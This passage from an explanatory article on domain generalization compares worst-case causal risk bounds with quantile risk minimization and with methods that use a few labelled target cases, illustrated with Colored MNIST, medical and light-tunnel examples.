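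For photographs, where a single feature has no clear meaning, each candidate is trained on a different combination of source domains, using image features from the pretrained model CLIP. This avoids drawing a causal graph of the pixels, but it doesn't provide a worst-case guarantee.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also note that their results for ERM, IRM and group DRO aren't directly comparable with those for CRO, because only CRO receives the diagram. They tested their search only on simulated systems and artificially coloured digits, so their experiments don't show how often a worst-case figure would hold in a hospital, where the diagram may be wrong. They call compelling real-world applications one of the most important frontiers for causal methods.

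### Should the worst case be the goal?

Even a correct causal diagram may allow changes that would never happen, such as a hospital starting to test only its healthy patients. Researchers can exclude such cases by working with experts to limit the size of each change, as Thams and colleagues do.

A more basic objection is that the worst case is the wrong thing to measure. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that worst cases are unlikely in practice and that training for them tends to make predictors too conservative. They instead treat domains as random draws from one large population of domains, and ask for a low risk in most of them. For a chosen share α, quantile risk minimization solves

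$$\min_{h,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{D}\{R_D(h) \le t\} \ge \alpha$$

where D is a randomly drawn domain. With α = 0.9, the classifier's risk must be at most t in 90% of domains. With α = 0.5, the method minimizes the median risk, and with α = 1 it returns to the worst case, except that it ignores domains with no chance of occurring.

For example, suppose agreement rates are spread evenly between 70% and 95% across domains. The colour-follower's risk then ranges from 5% to 30%, and it is at most 25% in four domains out of five. The colour-follower is therefore the better choice when α is below 80%, and the digit reader is better when α is above 80%. A causal search with a free colour mechanism would give the colour-follower a risk of 100%, although its risk is never above 30% in this population.

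This approach requires many domains instead of a graph. Suppose someone measures a fixed classifier's risk in several randomly drawn domains and takes the highest result as an upper limit on the risk in 90% of all domains. To be 95% sure the limit holds, they need 29 domains, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. With two domains, the chance that it holds is only 19%. Eastwood and colleagues also acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee is tight only with many domains.

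Their practical algorithm makes up for a shortage of domains by smoothing. It places a bell curve around the risk in each source and adds the curves, so the estimated distribution extends beyond the highest risk observed. In the usual Colored MNIST sources, the colour-follower's risks are 10% and 20%. A standard smoothing rule gives each curve a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. By this estimate, the risk is at most about 26% in 90% of domains and at most about 33% in 99%.

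The digit reader has a risk of 25% in both sources, so it looks better than the colour-follower once α exceeds about 88%. Smoothing can therefore lead to the right choice of classifier for the reversed domain, where the colour-follower is wrong 90% of the time. But this is no reason to believe the 33% figure, because it depends on the shape of the curves rather than on evidence about other domains.

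Eastwood and colleagues say that assumptions about which kinds of shift can occur are often difficult to justify and impossible to test. The same is true of the assumption that the next domain comes from the same population as the sources. That assumption is reasonable for one of their examples, a network of wildlife cameras in which each camera is a domain and new cameras are much like the old ones. It is less convincing for a hospital abroad with its own equipment and rules. The purpose matters as well. A company that runs a model in hundreds of hospitals may accept poor results in a few of them, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model needs to know how it will perform on its own patients.

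### What a few labelled target cases add

In practice, someone can often label a few target cases. Kostin and colleagues study how much causal knowledge helps when those labels are available. Their theory covers linear regression with a large source sample and a small target sample, and they assume that the mechanism that generates the outcome is the same in source and target.

The method trains one predictor on the source data for each candidate set of features, then splits the labelled target cases into two halves. It fits an ordinary regression on the first half and discards every candidate that differs too much from that regression. If no candidate remains, it uses the regression. Otherwise, it combines the remaining candidates into one predictor on the second half, discards those far from the combination, and repeats until the list stops shrinking or no candidate is close enough.

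With high probability, the result satisfies

$$\text{excess risk} \;\le\; \min\Big\{\, C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n_Q},\;\; \epsilon + \Delta_{\max} + 3r \,\Big\}$$

Excess risk is the error beyond that of the best linear predictor in the target. Here d is the number of features, $n_Q$ is the number of labelled target cases, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and C is a constant. The first term is what regression on the target data alone would achieve. In the second term, ε is the excess risk of the best candidate, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap between the best candidate and any other candidate the procedure might fail to reject, and r is the error due to limited source data.

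Causal knowledge therefore helps when the good candidates are much better than the bad ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the procedure can detect gaps of about $1/n_Q$, while picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target cases may require gaps of $1/\sqrt{n_Q}$. With 100 target cases, these gaps are 0.01 and 0.1. Kostin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reliably exploit gaps much smaller than $1/n_Q$, even with two candidates and unlimited source data.

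Their example with two causes and two effects shows when stable predictors are worth using. The following target errors come from their formulas:

| Shift t | All four features | Causes and $X_4$ | Causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The predictor that uses all four features is the best of the three if the shift is less than about 1.22, but its error has no upper limit, so it looks very poor in a worst-case analysis. Someone who knew the whole diagram but not the size of the shift couldn't tell which predictor to use.

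In simulations with only four labelled target cases, the procedure followed the full predictor at small shifts and the stable one at large shifts, even when its list contained every possible set of features. At medium shifts it couldn't reject all the bad candidates, and its error was higher when the list was longer. Using eight cases greatly reduced this problem. A correct diagram was therefore most useful when the shift was medium and there were very few labels.

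Kostin and colleagues also used measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarizing filters and sensors, whose causal structure is known from its physics. They trained on three domains with 10,000 measurements each and tested on a fourth, in which an intervention had strongly changed the data. The predictor trained on the pooled sources had the highest error. ICP and anchor regression did better, and the new procedure had low error with few labelled cases. However, the constants that determine which candidates the procedure rejects came from a rule of thumb that the theory doesn't cover.

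Labelled target cases can also refute a worst-case figure. If the digit reader's risk can't exceed 25%, the digit reader will make ten or more mistakes on 20 random target images at most 1.4% of the time, so ten mistakes would be strong evidence that the diagram is wrong. Five mistakes would be direct evidence about its risk on the target, which is what the user wanted to know, but wouldn't confirm the diagram.

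### What to report with a worst-case risk

A single percentage gives readers no way to judge any of this. A usable report also needs the diagram, the mechanisms that may change, the domain that the search found, evidence that the search finished, and the risk in each source. For the classifier ¬x in Example 3, the hand calculation supplies all of them:

| Item | Entry for ¬x, with a worst-case risk of 95.75% |
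|---|---|
| Selection diagram | X causes Y, and a hidden cause affects both; without the hidden cause, the risk would be 18.6% |
| Free mechanisms | X may differ from source 1 and Y from source 2, with no limit on the size of the change |
| Domain found | X = 1 and Y = 1 in 14% of cases; both 0 in 81.75%; X = 0 and Y = 1 in 4.25% |
| Convergence | Exact, with a proof that no plausible target is worse |
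| Source risk | 9.5% in source 1 and 5.45% in source 2 |

The entry for the diagram should include a reason for each missing arrow that matters and how adding it would change the figure. Here the hidden cause accounts for 77 percentage points, so a reader who doubts that it exists should also doubt the figure.

People who know the field can judge whether the worst-case domain is realistic. In the medicine example, X = 0 and Y = 0 means a healthy person who doesn't take the medicine. Such people make up less than 5% of either source but nearly 82% of the worst-case target. A doctor who considers this impossible can propose a limit, and the researcher can rerun the search with it.

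Running a neural search doesn't prove that the target it finds is the worst one, so the report should list the result of every run and show how closely the source models reproduce the source data.

The source risk is the part of a worst-case figure that is not caused by a change of domain. It accounts for all of the grey-scale classifier's 25% on Colored MNIST. For ¬x, at least 86 of the 95.75 percentage points come from moving to the worst-case target.
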